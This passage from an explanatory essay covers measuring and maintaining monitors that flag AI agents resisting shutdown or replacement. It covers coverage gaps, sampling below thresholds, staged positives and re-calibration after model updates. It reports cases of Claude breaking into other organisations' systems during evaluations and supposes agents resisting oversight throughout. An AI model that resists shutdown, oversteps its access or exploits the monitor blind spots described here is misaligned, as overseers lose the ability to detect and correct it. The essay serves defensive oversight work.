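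Still, the running example seems realistic. In the Opus 4.6 setup, a person read one full transcript for every 500 or so positives. OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, so 50 reviews a week is an ordinary workload for such a team. A second stage that removes 95% of positives passes on 5%, the same as in the pessimistic case above. That may be why Anthropic added a step between the filter and the human reviewers.

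These volumes show nothing about how common self-preservation is, because the monitors look for many kinds of misaligned action.

### Runs that nobody scored

Even with two good stages, a system misses every case in runs it never receives. This happened to Anthropic when it looked for cyber evaluations in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it reported three incidents on July 30, 2026. To save time, it had relied on an AI agent for the search, which left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access.

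Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts included one from a fourth incident, in January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber evaluations, training runs and subagent logs. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude read those in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

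All four involved unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, so none of the runs would count as resistance.

Finding four known incidents again is a useful but small test of the scan. Even if they had been a random sample of all such incidents, finding all four would show only that the catch rate is above 47%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search.

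The measured rate depends heavily on which runs are in the denominator. One of the first three incidents consisted of four runs, so the first search found six runs in about 141,000, or 1 in 23,500. Counting each incident as a single run would halve that rate. The wider scan found seven runs in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. This rate is so much lower mostly because few of the added transcripts gave Claude the same opportunity.

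For a monitor in regular use, coverage belongs in the catch rate:

system TPR = share of resisting runs scored × probe's TPR × reader's pass rate × share that people recognise

If the operator in the example scores 80% of runs and the rest are no different, people receive 3.6 real cases a week instead of 4.5. If all the resistance happens in a deployment that nobody connected to the monitor, they receive none, and the measured error rates don't change. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, therefore recommends that companies report the share of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. An operator can check coverage by comparing the number of runs the monitor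 scored with the number in its billing or computing records.

Anthropic's first stage is also worth copying because it searched for opportunities to do harm rather than for suspicious behaviour. A similar search for self-preservation would find every run that mentions a shutdown, a replacement or a terminated process. If it flagged 1.9% of a million runs and included all ten real cases, the reader would forward nine of them, twice as many as with the probe. But the harmless runs it flagged would all mention these events too, so the reader might forward 5% of them, producing 950 false alarms a week.

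### Sampling below the threshold

People normally see only flagged runs, so they can't tell how many real cases the probe missed. To estimate this, the operator has to read some of the 990,000 runs below the threshold, which contain about five real cases a week.

A purely random sample is nearly useless here. Weighted sampling takes a larger share of the high-scoring runs, where missed cases are more likely, and then corrects for the oversampling. If a run had a 1 in 20 chance of selection and is confirmed as a missed case, it counts as 20 missed cases. The table shows the expected results for the equal-spread monitor.

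| Weekly sample of unflagged runs | Who reads it | Real cases found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | People | 1 in 76 years |
| 50 of the 10,000 just below the threshold | People | 1 in 3.6 years |
| 5,000 of the 10,000 just below the threshold | Reader, then people | 1 every 2 weeks |
| 5,000 of the other 980,000 | Reader, then people | 1 a year |

The last two rows together would send people about 50 more false alarms a week, doubling their work. In return, the operator would know within a few months roughly how many cases fall just short of the threshold. The estimate for lower scores would remain poor. Each case found there represents about 218 missed cases, so the estimate would be zero in most years and jump by 218 whenever a case is found. After a full year without finding one, the upper bound would still be about 13 missed cases a week.

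The check is much better at finding a large failure. If a new deployment produced 1,000 resisting runs a week and the probe gave them all ordinary scores, the random sample of 5,000 would include about five of them, and the reader would forward four or five in the first week.

All of this assumes that the reader recognises 90% of the cases the probe missed, which may be too high if those cases are subtle. People should therefore read a few unflagged runs themselves. Anthropic did something similar to check the models that grade its training runs and evaluations. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, and chose a substantial minority of them by random sampling, text searches or other methods that don't use model scores. They found few important misses. Reading on that scale can reveal a common failure, but is unlikely to reveal one that affects 1 run in 100,000.

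### Staged positives in live traffic

An operator can measure the catch rate directly by inserting staged resisting runs into live traffic. This works equally well at any base rate because the operator decides how many positives there are. Each staged run should go through both stages and on to a reviewer who doesn't know it is staged. For an activation probe, the operator has to replay the transcript through the monitored model, since a transcript contains no activations.

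If the operator inserts 20 known positive runs a week and the system TPR is 45%, nine should reach human reviewers on average. With no change in the TPR, four or fewer would reach them in only about 2% of weeks, so a collapse would show up quickly. Reliably detecting a fall from 45% to 40% would take much longer, about 770 independent runs or around nine months.

The count should cover the runs that reach people rather than all the runs that the first stage flags. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish the share of runs that reach people, the share that reviewers escalate and the delay before detection. Anthropic has begun testing the later stages by adding five transcripts to a day's traffic. The transcripts came from a red-teaming exercise in which people had staged the misbehaviour, and the second stage surfaced four of them. With only five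 transcripts, the 95% interval for the share surfaced runs from 28% to 99%.

Staged runs also give reviewers practice. In the example, they would see nine staged cases and 4.5 real ones a week among the false alarms. But they might start to dismiss real cases as drills, so they should escalate everything that looks like resistance and let someone else check which cases were staged. The operator has to keep staged runs out of the probe's training data and out of any estimate of the base rate.

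This check can't measure how well the system detects resistance unlike anything in the staged set, so the measured TPR could stay at 45% while the real TPR is close to zero.

### Score quantiles and confirmed cases

The operator can detect changes in harmless runs without anyone reading them by recording each week the score that 1% of runs exceed. If every score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, a threshold set for an FPR of 1% would flag about 13,000 runs instead of 10,000. If runs were independent, chance alone would move that number by only about 100. They aren't, so the operator should compare any change with the usual variation between past weeks. The operator should also track each deployment separately, because a rise in one can hide a fall in another.

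Quantiles reveal almost nothing about resistance itself. If resisting runs rose from 10 to 100 a week, the probe would flag 45 more runs, which is well within the normal variation. If resisting runs started to score lower while harmless ones stayed the same, the quantiles wouldn't change.

The tenfold rise would be obvious after human review, where people would confirm about 45 real cases a week instead of 4.5. A doubling would be harder to see, because about 4% of normal weeks would have nine or more confirmed cases by chance. Only about 1% of normal weeks would have none, so a week without any should prompt an investigation. It could mean that agents resisted less or that the system missed more, and the staged positives can help to show which.

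### A new threshold after every model update

A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. After the model is updated, the probe's scores may be on a different scale or only weakly related to resistance. A transcript reader is less affected, but its error rates can also change if the new model describes its work differently.

Resetting the threshold is quick. At full traffic, the operator can collect 10,000 ordinary runs from the new model in less than two hours, enough to estimate that the true FPR is between about 0.8% and 1.2%. Checking the reader's pass rate takes longer because it requires about a week of flagged runs. While both versions are in use, each needs its own threshold.

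Resetting the threshold to flag 1% of runs fixes the number of alerts but not necessarily the catch rate. A probe whose scores had become random would still flag 1% of runs, but it would catch only about 1% of the resisting ones, or one every ten weeks. Replaying the staged positives through the new model would reveal this failure immediately.

Retraining the probe produces a new monitor, even on the same data. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs 100 times with different random starting values. For one design, the weighted test error was 7.6% for the median version, 4.5% for the version that did best on the validation data, and 2.2% for the version with the lowest test error. The operator therefore has to measure both FPR and TPR again after retraining.

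A new reader needs the same tests, and the reader may change often. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 as its first-stage reader in the setup with 10,000 positives a week and Opus 4.6 in the next setup. By August 2026 it had moved one of its two monitors to Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the equal-spread system would give people only about 20 real cases a month. That is too few to measure a new reader's catch rate before the next one replaces it, so the catch rate has to be measured on the staged positives.
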